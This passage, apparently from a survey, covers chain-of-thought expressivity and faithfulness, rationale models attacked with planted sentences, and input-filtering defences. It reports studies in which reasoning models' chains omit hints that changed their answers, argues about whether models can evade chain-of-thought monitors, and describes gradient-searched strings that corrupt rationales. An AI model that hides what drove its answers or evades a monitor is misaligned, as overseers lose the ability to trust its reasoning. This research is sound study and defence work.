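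Feng and colleagues prove that no transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can directly evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length. The proof assumes that the two classes differ and that the model stores numbers with a precision that grows only logarithmically with the input length. The expressions use whole numbers modulo a prime, to avoid rounding. With written steps, a transformer with five layers and a fixed width can evaluate them by simplifying one operation at a time.

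The number of steps matters too. For an input of length *n*, let CoT(t(n)) be the set of problems that a transformer can solve with t(n) written steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, prove that

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n).

TIME and SPACE are the problems that a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, can solve with about that much time or memory. If the number of written steps grows only with log *n*, the transformer gains little. If it grows in proportion to *n*, the transformer can follow any process with a fixed set of states, such as the moving cups. With a polynomial number of steps, it can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. The left half of the formula assumes an idealized form of attention and a slight change to how the layers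 normalize their inputs.

Li and colleagues reach a similar result for models with constant precision. In their construction, each written token records the output of one gate, so T steps can reproduce a circuit of T gates. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results still place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

These theorems concern what a model could compute with some setting of its parameters, not whether training will find that setting. They also concern inputs of unlimited length, so a large model may well solve a short serial problem in a single pass. A proof can let each token stand for one intermediate value, but it doesn't require the tokens to be readable by people.

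### Dots in place of words

If this account is right, filler tokens such as dots should help with some problems but not others. They add positions where the model can compute in parallel, but they don't carry any result back to the first layer. A transformer with a polynomial number of filler tokens therefore remains in TC⁰.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) uses a problem that splits into parallel parts. Given a list of digit pairs or triples, the model must decide whether the digits of any three entries add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three qualify, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10. The model can check different combinations at different dots. On lists of 12 entries, a small transformer scored 100% with dots and 66% without them, even though the version without dots trained for five times as many passes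 through the data.

The models learned this method with help from written chains that broke the problem into independent sums, which made up half of their training data. Models trained on dots alone stayed at about 71% accuracy on a harder version of the problem, no better than answering directly. Training on chains in which later steps depended on earlier ones also failed to teach the models to use dots. Pfau and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, which is consistent with Wei and colleagues' finding that dots did not help.

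Larger models have since changed that. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large open-weight models that had no special training on filler. One task gives equations such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, mixed with others, and asks for 3da − 79. Starting from 51, the model has to calculate 102, 81, 243 and then 164. Filler between the question and the answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Counting or reciting the alphabet worked about as well as dots, but filler before the question did not help. The gains were much smaller on some other tasks, and a large Qwen model improved on only one of the two kinds of task reported for it.

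The researchers also found intermediate values such as the 81 in the model's internal activity at the filler positions. To test whether the model used these values, they copied the stored activity at those positions from one problem into another with the same arithmetic but a different middle value. The answer changed in about 35% of cases, and in 6% it became the other problem's answer.

The gain is compatible with the theory even though the task is serial, because four operations are few enough to fit into the layers of a large model. Brauer and colleagues found that the activity looked more like an ordinary single pass spread over more positions than like a written derivation, where each value appears just before the model writes it. Filler can therefore help a model make better use of its available depth without adding any.

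### Wrong steps that still help

Even when the tokens are words, they may not need to be correct. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) rewrote the worked examples in a prompt so that the reasoning was invalid. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid steps add 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtract 35 to get 39. The invalid steps subtract 32 from 42 to find that the sister has 10 more than Leah, add 35 to get 45, then subtract an unexplained 6 to get the same 39.

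On 800 GSM8K problems, a version of InstructGPT scored 15.4% with no steps in the examples, 48.5% with valid steps and 39.5% with invalid ones. Invalid steps therefore produced about 24 of the 33 points gained with valid steps. But when the model got a new problem right after seeing invalid steps, its own steps were almost always sound, so it had not copied the bad logic. The examples seem to have helped mainly by showing the model what kind of text to write, and it could already supply the correct reasoning.

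Other features of the examples mattered more than validity. Accuracy fell to 23.1% when the steps were in scrambled order. It fell to 11.0%, below the score with no steps, when the steps' numbers and wording were unrelated to the question.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, a trace of the search and the correct path. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm, so a program could check every step. For a second set of models, the researchers swapped the traces between mazes, so that each maze came with the trace of a search through a different one.

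On mazes like those in training, models trained without traces found a valid path 10.0% of the time, compared with 79.9% for models trained on correct traces and 83.3% for models trained on swapped ones. On a second type of maze, which resembles a cave with open areas and loops, the models trained on swapped traces scored 89.1% and those trained on correct traces 56.2%. None of the traces written by the models trained on swapped traces was a valid search of the maze they were given.

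So a model can need the extra tokens even when nothing in them is true. The tokens may serve as filler, although the study did not look inside the models to check. Consistency seems to matter, since swapping only a small share of the traces lowered accuracy. The models were small and trained for a single task, but the researchers report largely similar results from fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The results probably differ from those with irrelevant examples in Wang and colleagues' prompts because training on half a million examples can teach a model a new use for the tokens, which a handful of examples in a prompt cannot do.

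The content of an explanation clearly matters when a model receives it in ordinary language. In *Explanations explained*, Zaninello, Dessì and colleagues (2025) had one model write an explanation and another use it as a hint. Some explanations gave reasons for the right label, and others described conditions under which that label might not hold. The researchers used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in both roles.

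On e-SNLI, average accuracy was 50% without an explanation. Explanations supporting the right label raised it to between 64% and 95%, depending on which model wrote them. With explanations against the right label, accuracy was 42% when either of two models wrote them, but 60% when the third did, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Its explanations often began with useful general reasoning, and the length limit cut off the part that argued for the wrong label. On a similar task in Italian, explanations against the right label lowered accuracy from 47% to between 20% and 34%.

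The answers therefore changed with the content of the explanations, in both directions. The size of the gains is less informative, because the writer of the explanations knew the right label, while a model explaining its own answer does not. The researchers masked words such as "contradiction", but an explanation of why two sentences conflict can still reveal that they do.

### Causes that the chain leaves out

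None of these experiments shows whether an ordinary chain of thought is faithful. One way to test this is to add something to the prompt that changes the answer, then check whether the chain mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with biased prompts, such as worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern. According to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the model's answers in that study followed the bias, while its chains gave other reasons without mentioning it.

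Reasoning models write much longer chains, but these can also omit what influenced the answer. In 2025, a team at Anthropic inserted six types of hint into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to Young's summary in *Lie to Me* (2026). The chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a longer chain is not a sign of a more faithful one. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that reasoning models from Alibaba, Google and DeepSeek still mentioned such hints more often than seven ordinary models, which rarely did, with large differences between types of hint.

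Young extended the Anthropic test to 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and models acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of these cases. The rate also varied with the type of hint, and models acknowledged a user's suggested answer in 53.9% of the cases where it had changed their own. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than model size did.

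These percentages depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgment. Three automatic methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and for suggested answers, two of the methods agreed barely more than expected by chance. Small differences between models or studies are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

Researchers also dispute whether the test measures the right thing. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose a hint points to option B, and the model then works out an argument for B that its answer depends on. The chain describes part of what produced the answer but omits the hint. It fails Barez and colleagues' strict standard, under which no important cause may be missing, but it might still help an observer predict the model's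 answers to related questions.

### Cutting and altering the chain

Lanham and colleagues instead changed the chain itself, using a 175-billion-parameter assistant model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They first cut each chain off after each sentence in turn and asked the model for its answer at that point. If the model gives the same answer with none of the chain as with all of it, the chain probably did not affect the answer.

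The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

In a second test, the researchers put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. In one AQuA question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The original chain multiplied the two figures and reached the right answer, 7.2%. After the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%. The model was clearly using its steps here. The tasks ranked in nearly the same order as in the first test, with AQuA again at the top.

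How much the answer depended on the chain was only weakly related to how much the chain improved accuracy. Answers on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, depended on the chain second most, but the chain raised accuracy by only 1 point. On HellaSwag, which asks for the best continuation of a text, the chain changed some answers and lowered accuracy by almost 5 points.

Rewording the chains made little difference to accuracy, so the benefit did not come from information hidden in the exact phrasing. But these tests can show only that the answer depends on the text. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent view of the model's internal reasoning, and a chain that affects the answer may still omit another cause.

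### When a model needs its steps

Lanham and colleagues suggest that the model relied on its chain for AQuA because it could not do the problems well without one. Comparisons between models of different sizes give this idea some support. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after writing a chain more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, where the researchers could control the difficulty, models relied on their chains less when the models were larger or the sums were easier.

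The experiments with hints test models where they least need a chain, because copying a hinted option takes no written working. On a long serial problem, a model has to write out its intermediate results, because the text is the only place from which it can feed them back into its first layer. As Brauer and colleagues recount, Emmons and colleagues argue that when a task requires the chain, models struggle to evade a monitor that reads it unless they get significant help. They propose asking whether a chain is informative enough for monitoring, rather than whether it is completely faithful.

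The reply is sound for calculations that take more steps than the model's layers can perform, but which tasks need written steps depends on the model. The results with filler show that large models can now do several steps of arithmetic without writing any of them down. The maze experiment shows that a model can depend heavily on its intermediate tokens even when they do not describe the problem. A chain can also contain every step of a necessary calculation without mentioning the reason the model chose it, such as a hint.

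### Accuracy without a true account

The steps in a chain of thought can be correct without accurately describing how the model reached its answer. On long serial problems, a correct answer usually requires correct steps, because later steps build on earlier results and an error like the 20% in the television problem carries through to the answer. The steps do not have to record everything that influenced the answer. When the model can solve a problem within its layers, correct steps matter less, and dots in place of the steps may also help.

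Rewarding correct answers does not reliably make the written steps valid. Valmeekam and colleagues trained their maze models further with Group Relative Policy Optimization, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, and rewarded only the solution. The model previously trained on correct traces of cave-like mazes improved from 56.2% to 89.1% on such mazes, but the share of its correct solutions with a fully valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The check is strict, since a single illegal operation invalidates a whole trace, and the model trained on the other type of maze kept almost all of its traces valid. Still, both models became more accurate, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would not have noticed that one model's traces were getting worse.

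## Selecting the relevant text before predicting

A chain of thought leaves a planted sentence in the input, but a rationale model can delete it before the predictor answers, as in the Super Bowl example. Chen and colleagues measured how often this works on five datasets with three kinds of planted text.

### How the rationalizer learns what to keep

The input *x* consists of *L* units, which are sentences in some tasks and tokens in others. The rationalizer marks each unit 0 or 1 to form a mask *z*, and the predictor receives z ⊙ x, the input without the units marked 0. Chen and colleagues built the rationalizer and the predictor each from BERT, a 2018 Google model that encodes text but does not generate it. Their full-context model is a single BERT.

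The training data usually contain the right answers but no indication of which sentences matter. The rationalizer's only guide is how well the predictor does with the text it receives. One of the two rationale models in the study uses a loss from Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*:

ℓ(x, y) = E[−log p(y | z ⊙ x)] + β · KL[p(z | x) ‖ p(z)],

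where E is the average over masks drawn from p(z | x). The first term is small when the selected text leads the predictor to the right answer. On its own, it would give the rationalizer no reason to leave anything out. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the rationalizer's selection probabilities with a fixed prior, under which every unit has the same probability π of selection. The number β sets how much this term counts. The name "information bottleneck" refers to the aim of passing on as little of the input as possible while keeping what determines the answer.

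If the rationalizer keeps a sentence with probability θ, that sentence adds

θ log(θ/π) + (1 − θ) log((1 − θ)/(1 − π))

to the KL term. With π = 0.4, a probability of 0.9 costs 0.55, a probability of 0.1 costs 0.23, and a probability of 0.4 costs nothing. The rationalizer therefore pays for being sure about a sentence in either direction, and training makes it sure only where this improves the predictions enough.

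Training relies on small adjustments, which is a problem when a unit can only be kept or dropped. The bottleneck model therefore during training uses mask values between 0 and 1, computed from the selection scores and random noise (the Gumbel-Softmax method). At test time it keeps only the highest-scoring fraction π of units. Chen and colleagues set π to match the usual length of human rationales, from 0.1 for beer reviews to 0.7 for SQuAD, a set of questions about encyclopedia passages.

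This quota can help an attacker because the rationalizer always selects *k* sentences, even if only one is relevant. A planted sentence only has to rank among the top *k* to be selected. On SQuAD, where the model keeps 70% of the sentences, it leaves out a planted sentence only if that sentence ranks in the bottom 30%.

The other rationale model, *SPECTRA* (Guerreiro and Martins, 2021), selects without any randomness. For each input, a solver finds the mask

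z = argmax [score(z′) − ½‖z′‖²], subject to Σ z′ₜ ≤ B.

The score adds up how useful the selected units seem and can also favor neighboring units. The subtracted term discourages long selections, and the budget *B* is π times *L*. The same input and parameters always give the same mask. The solver supplies the gradients that the rationalizer needs for training.

Selecting text usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs, but it doesn't have to. On MultiRC, which asks whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is right, Paranjape and colleagues' full-context model scored 66.8 and their bottleneck model scored 62.1. A model given only the sentences people had marked as relevant scored 76.6. The bottleneck model therefore lost accuracy because it selected the wrong sentences, and a rationalizer that selected well enough would beat the full-context model even on clean inputs.

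### Three attacks and two measures

Chen and colleagues inserted one sentence at the beginning or the end of each test input and averaged the results for the two positions. The models had not encountered such attacks in training. The weakest attack was a random string of words, and the next weakest was an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia. Each lowered every model's score by only about 1 or 2 points.

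The third attack inserts a sentence that imitates the question or the relevant part of the text. For the claim "Jennifer Lopez was married", a program swaps the name and replaces other words with their antonyms, which gives "Jason Bourne was unmarried". In a positive beer review, the inserted sentence might be "The tea looks horrible." All the results below are for this attack. It is still mild because it does not use the model's parameters. Chen and colleagues expected attacks computed from the model's gradients would probably break all the models, and left them out.

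The selection itself was evaluated with two measures. Gold rationale F1 compares the units the model selected with those that people marked. F1 equals 2PR/(P + R), where *P* is the share of selected units that people also marked and *R* is the share of marked units that the model selected. Attack capture rate is the share of the planted text that ends up in the rationale.

Take the claim "Cars may use the Alder Bridge" and this passage, in which the last sentence is the attack:

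1. The Alder Bridge crosses the harbor.
2. It opened in 1931.
3. Its upper deck is open to cars.
4. About 9,000 cars cross it every day.
5. Cars may not use the Birch Tunnel.

People have marked sentences 3 and 4, and the rationalizer keeps two sentences.

| Sentences kept | Gold rationale F1 | Attack capture rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 and 5 | 0 | 1 |

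When the model keeps sentences 3 and 5, only one of them is marked and it misses the other marked sentence, so *P*, *R* and F1 are all 0.5. Keeping 2 and 3 gives the same F1, although the sentence about the tunnel is harmful and the date of opening is harmless, so agreement with people doesn't measure resistance to attack.

When the units are tokens, the capture rate can also understate how much an attack affects the model. A model that selects only "horrible" from "The tea looks horrible" has captured just a quarter of the attack, but that is the word that harms the prediction.

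### Scores under attack

The table gives each model's score before and after the attack. The scores are F1 for SQuAD and accuracy for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Full context | Bottleneck | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Does the passage support the claim? | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| MultiRC | Is the proposed answer right? | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
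| SQuAD | Find the answer in the passage | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer | Is the review positive about appearance? | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel | Is the review positive about cleanliness? | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

The method worked best on the beer reviews. The full-context and bottleneck models started from the same accuracy, but adding a sentence about tea lowered the full-context model's by 34.3 points and the bottleneck model's by only 5.8. On the hotel reviews, the bottleneck model lost more than the full-context model, and SPECTRA's accuracy fell to barely above the 50% that a model would get by always giving the same answer.

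Chen and colleagues judged robustness by how far a model's score dropped under attack, and on this measure the rationale models did better on four of the five datasets. But a model can lose fewer points and still score lower under attack. On SQuAD, the bottleneck model lost 20.6 points and the full-context model lost 28.1, yet the full-context model still scored higher under attack (59.1 against 56.5). On FEVER, SPECTRA also lost less than the full-context model but finished below it. On MultiRC, the bottleneck model's drop was 5.9 points smaller, mostly because it started lower, and it led by only 0.6 points under attack.

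The choice between the two designs also depends on how often attacks occur. If a share *q* of the inputs contains an attack, the full-context model's accuracy on FEVER is 90.7 − 12.8q and the bottleneck model's is 87.8 − 5.2q. The bottleneck model is therefore more accurate only when *q* exceeds about 38%. On MultiRC the threshold is about 90%, and on SQuAD the full-context model is more accurate at any rate of attack. The beer reviews are the only dataset on which the bottleneck model loses no accuracy on inputs without an attack.

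### Why attacks get through

The failure on hotel reviews came from the choice of words in the inserted sentence. When Chen and colleagues inserted "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean", the bottleneck model selected the adjective 98.5% of the time, compared with 50% for "old" or "new". The model trained on beer reviews selected "horrible" or "fabulous" from a sentence about tea in only 20.5% of cases.

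The hotel task is about cleanliness, so a word like "dirty" usually settles the answer. The rationalizer had apparently learned which words matter but not that they have to describe the hotel. Its low capture rate on this dataset, 18.4%, is weak evidence that it ignored the attack, because the adjective is only one of the attack's four or five words. A model that always selected the adjective and nothing else would capture only 20% to 25% of the attack.

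The position of the attack also matters. On SQuAD, the bottleneck model fell from 77.1 to 72.1 when the attack came last and to 40.9 when it came first. The 56.5 in the table is the average of these two results, so it understates the damage an attacker could do by choosing the position. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models learn from their training data where the evidence tends to be.

Training on human rationales made the bottleneck model more vulnerable to attack. The researchers trained a second bottleneck model with an extra loss term, −γ Σₜ z*ₜ log p(zₜ | x), where z*ₜ is 1 for the units that people marked and γ is a weight. On MultiRC, this raised gold rationale F1 from 15.8 to 36.1, but it also raised the attack capture rate from 35.8% to 58.7%. The drop under attack grew on all three datasets with human rationales, from 5.2 to 8.8 points on FEVER, from 1.8 to 5.0 on MultiRC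 and from 20.6 to 30.0 on SQuAD.

Chen and colleagues think the model may overfit to the human rationales. A more specific reason may be that the attack's planted sentence, which a program built from the question, shares words with the question, as the sentences people mark tend to do. The extra term rewards the model for selecting marked sentences, but training contains no planted sentences from which it could learn the difference.

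Despite the larger drops, the guided models did almost as well under attack as the unguided ones. On FEVER, the guided model scored 81.4 under attack, against 82.6 without guidance, and the two were within 0.1 point of each other on MultiRC and SQuAD. Human rationales raised accuracy on clean inputs, but the attack removed that gain.

### Training the rationalizer to skip planted text

The FEVER results suggest that a better rationalizer would make the model more accurate. When the bottleneck model selected the real evidence and left out the attack, it was right 91.1% of the time, compared with 83.3% when it selected both and 73.6% when it selected only the attack. The groups contain different questions, some of which may be easier than others, but this order is what one would expect if selecting the attack causes errors. The model selected the evidence without the attack in only 32% of cases.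 The version with human guidance did so in 11%, because it selected both in 77%.

Chen and colleagues therefore tried augmented rationale training. They inserted two random Wikipedia sentences at random positions in each training passage and added a loss that penalized the rationalizer for selecting them. The method does not require knowing the attack in advance.

| Model | FEVER | FEVER, augmented | MultiRC | MultiRC, augmented |
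|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context with human rationales | 91.9 → 77.1 | 91.8 → 78.7 | 71.5 → 64.0 | 69.3 → 64.8 |
| Bottleneck | 87.8 → 82.6 | 87.6 → 87.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 65.8 → 65.5 |
| Bottleneck with human rationales | 90.2 → 81.4 | 90.0 → 86.1 | 68.7 → 63.7 | 70.3 → 65.7 |

The augmented bottleneck model lost only 0.6 points under attack on FEVER. The full-context model in the first row helps explain why. It learned to mark relevant sentences as a side task and received the same augmented training, but its predictor still read the whole passage. It gained 1.6 points under attack on FEVER, compared with 4.4 for the bottleneck model. Learning to recognize irrelevant text helped much more on FEVER when the model also had to delete it, though the difference was smaller on MultiRC.

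Before augmented training, the bottleneck model selected the attack text in 56% of the FEVER examples, and afterwards in 9%. It also selected the real evidence slightly more often than before, so the improvement did not come from discarding evidence. The size of the improvement is surprising because the training used random Wikipedia sentences unrelated to the claim, while the attack at test time closely imitates the claim.

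Rationale models can also be trained directly on attack text so that they learn to leave it out. In *Learning to Ignore Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained models this way. The models ignored over 90% of attack tokens and were about 10% more robust than the baselines on three datasets. This also worked better than only adding attacked examples to the training data, which again suggests that the deletion step helps in a way that extra data alone does not.

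### When the selected text is not the evidence

The text that a rationale model selects determines its answer but is not necessarily a good reason for it. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly labelled a beer review as positive about appearance, with a single full stop as its rationale.

This can happen even if full stops are equally common in positive and negative reviews. Suppose that early in training the rationalizer selects full stops more often from positive reviews. The predictor, which receives only the selected text, learns that a full stop means "positive". Selecting full stops from positive reviews then improves the predictions, so training makes the rationalizer do it more. In symbols, a pattern T can be uninformative in the data, with P(y | T) = P(y), but informative when a particular rationalizer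 g selects the text, with P(y | T, g) ≠ P(y).

To test this, Liu and colleagues trained a rationalizer to select about 10% of each review, without rewarding it for selecting useful text. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on its training data. The fragments contained little evidence, since a predictor trained on full reviews was only about 58% accurate on them. The first predictor did not stay as accurate on new reviews, so the experiment shows that a predictor can easily learn such a code, but not that the code works on new reviews.

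They address this by training a third network to find text that pushes the predictor toward the wrong label. Text that really supports a positive label should be hard to use as evidence for a negative one, but a full stop can be used to signal either. The predictor learns to assign equal probability to both labels when it receives such ambiguous text, so selecting it no longer helps the rationalizer.

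An attacker can also target the rationale instead of the answer. In *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024) searched for short strings of tokens that change what the rationalizer selects but not what the predictor answers. They inserted five tokens at each of five positions. They then used the model's gradients to replace one token at a time with whichever candidate worked best, for up to 100 rounds. The resulting strings work on any input from the dataset.

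The contrast with Chen and colleagues' handwritten attack is clear in a test of SPECTRA on beer reviews. The handwritten sentences lowered accuracy from 91.1% to 76.9% but barely changed gold rationale F1, which went from 38.3 to 37.0. The searched strings left accuracy almost unchanged, at 91.1% after 91.7%, but lowered F1 from 38.6 to 26.9, and the rationalizer selected 51% of the planted tokens. A person checking the rationale would see a correct answer with nonsense as its justification. (SPECTRA lost 14 points to the handwritten attack here and only 5.7 in Chen and colleagues' own test, so its robustness seems to depend on details of the training and the test.)

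The weakness appeared in all five kinds of rationale model that the team tested. Neither human rationales nor a stronger encoder prevented it. Training that made the answers more robust did little to protect the rationales, so a defense that protects the answer may leave the explanation open to manipulation. The search requires full access to the model, but strings found on one model also worked on others, though somewhat less effectively.

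### Asking a language model to filter its input

These rationale models need training for each task. A general language model can instead follow an instruction to remove irrelevant text. *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (Weston and Sukhbaatar, 2023) uses the same model twice. The model first rewrites the input *x* as a shorter version *x′* that contains only the relevant parts and the question, and then answers from *x′* alone.

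In one example, Megan has 5 pieces of candy, Mary has three times as many and adds 10 more, and Max has 1,000 more books than Mary. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B-chat included the books in its equation and concluded that Mary has 328 pieces. After rewriting the problem without the sentence about Max, it calculated 3 × 5 + 10 = 25.

Filtering raised accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3% on math problems that contained an irrelevant sentence on the same topic. The model wrote out its steps in both conditions, so chain of thought alone was not enough to prevent the distraction. The researchers also asked trivia questions in which the user gave an opinion about the answer, sometimes a wrong one. Accuracy was 62.8% with the opinion in the prompt, 80.3% with filtering and 82.0% when the original prompt contained no opinion. Telling the model to answer in an unbiased way, without filtering, raised accuracy to 71.7%.

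To test whether deletion is necessary, one variant gave the model both the filtered text and the original. Accuracy on the trivia questions fell from 80.3% to 74.5%. Weston and Sukhbaatar conclude that the irrelevant text must be removed because it will influence the model as long as the model can read it. The comparison used only 200 prompts, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the drop agrees with the results of augmented training on FEVER, where the model that could still read everything gained least.

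The rationale model's mask can only delete text, whereas a language model that filters by rewriting produces new text, which may leave out or change something important. Weston and Sukhbaatar noticed that weaker models sometimes cut off long passages when copying them. Removing the user's opinion also removes its benefit when the opinion is right. Rewriting takes extra computation and does not always remove the distraction. Free-text explanations carry a related risk. Ross and colleagues (2022) found in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that training models to write such explanations can make the models less robust.

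### Filters for newer models

Later work has tested filtering on reasoning models, with mixed results. *Contextual Drag* (2026), which studies errors in the context, found that a filtering step returned two OpenAI models to about their original accuracy on problems from the 2024 AIME. gpt-oss-20b scored 51.9% with a clean prompt, 17.5% with an error in its context and 53.1% when a filtering step came first. The larger gpt-oss-120b scored 66.3%, 43.8% and 63.8% under the same conditions. A mistaken solution to a mathematical problem may be comparatively easy to filter out, because the model can solve the problem again without it.

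Documents and conversations are harder. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added distracting text to 11 datasets on question answering, reasoning, tool use and other tasks. The average score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 77.8 to 48.0 when the distractors were written to resemble the question. This average is a harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to the lowest scores, and the drop varied widely by task. The model's score fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on questions that combine several documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics exam.

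Lee and colleagues tried three methods in which a language model reorganizes or refines the context, and none helped much. They removed only part of the noise and sometimes threw away information that the task required. This is because the filter is a language model that has to read the distracting text, so whatever misleads the answering model can also mislead the filter. The same applies to every filter of this kind, including System 2 Attention.

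Their alternative rewards the model during training for selecting the relevant text. While it reasons, the model writes out the useful part of the context between special markers, and a second model checks this against the known relevant passage. The model being trained earns one reward for a match and another for a correct answer. With distractors that resemble the question, rewarding only correct answers raised the average score of Qwen3-4B from 24.6 to 31.5, and using both rewards raised it to 33.4. For the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, the score rose from 41.6 to 42.3 with the answer reward alone and to 44.4 with both. The selection reward thus added about 2 points for each model. Unlike a rationale model, this one can still read the distractors when it answers, which may limit the gain.

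Ordinary training with distractors can also help. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that irrelevant documents at first reduced that language model's scores on factual questions by 30% to 40%, but by 10% after training on questions accompanied by irrelevant context. This approach resembles augmented rationale training without a separate rationalizer. Like the full-context models in Chen and colleagues' study, the model did not become immune to distractors.

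There are also ways to keep text from influencing the answer without deleting it from the prompt. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, looked for the parts of a model through which irrelevant text interferes with the answer. When they put "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is", the model's internal score for "Berlin" fell, even though the added sentence names no other capital. They traced part of the drop to a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. The added sentence drew some of these heads' attention away from the question, and their support for the right answer weakened.

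The researchers then prevented about ten heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, from attending to anything before the question. On average across four tasks, this recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to irrelevant text. The models kept most of the benefit of useful context, because mostly different heads retrieve relevant information. The operator has to know where the question begins, but doesn't need a filter to judge whether the text before it is relevant. But the distractors in these experiments were unrelated to the question and didn't suggest a competing answer. An attacker's sentence is related to the question and does suggest a competing answer, so the heads that retrieve useful evidence may be the ones that pick it up.

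## Written explanations against misleading examples

A model can make errors on input nobody has tampered with if the examples it learned from contained a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in those examples but not in general. *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues* (Ludan, Meng and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that learns to detect offensive posts from data in which all the offensive posts mention a username. The model may then flag a harmless post because it contains an "@". Several research groups have tried to prevent such errors with free-text explanations of why an example has its label.

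### Cues in the data, and tests that expose them

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of labelling the relation between two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, as "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". The correct label depends on both sentences, but in *SNLI*, the dataset to which Camburu and colleagues added explanations, a model can often predict it from the hypothesis alone. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that a small classifier scored 89.4% with both sentences and 61.6% with only the hypothesis, where random guessing gives 33.3%. Certain words help predict the label. Ross and colleagues found that "sleeping" and "nobody" are associated with contradiction and "outdoors" with entailment. The strongest cue they found was word overlap between premise and hypothesis, which is associated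 with entailment.

Researchers build challenge sets in which such cues point to the wrong label. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced one called HANS in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. For example, the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", and a model can get this label right just by checking that every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. If the same words are rearranged into the premise "The actor was paid by the judge", the shortcut still gives entailment, but the premise no longer implies the hypothesis.

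Training on ordinary data does little to discourage this shortcut. In MNLI, a widely used training set, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs that fit it and only 261 that contradict it. About half of the 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could handle them with a second shortcut. BERT trained on MNLI did well on MNLI's own test questions but got 0% on HANS pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

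ANLI and PAWS are two other challenge sets. ANLI was built in three rounds. In each round, people wrote NLI examples that a model got wrong, and researchers trained a stronger model on those examples before the next round. PAWS tests whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing, using pairs that share most of their words, such as "flights from Rome to Oslo" and "flights from Oslo to Rome". Its ordinary counterpart is QQP, a collection of question pairs from Quora.

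### Explanations in the worked examples

The worked examples in a prompt can also contain spurious cues. *DecodingTrust* (2023) tested their effect on natural language inference and found that they misled GPT-3.5 more easily than GPT-4.

He, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, added an explanation to each of the eight worked examples in their prompts. People had to write only one explanation per label. GPT-3.5 used these as models to explain the other examples, given their correct labels. Given all eight explained examples, the model under test then produced an explanation and a label for each new input.

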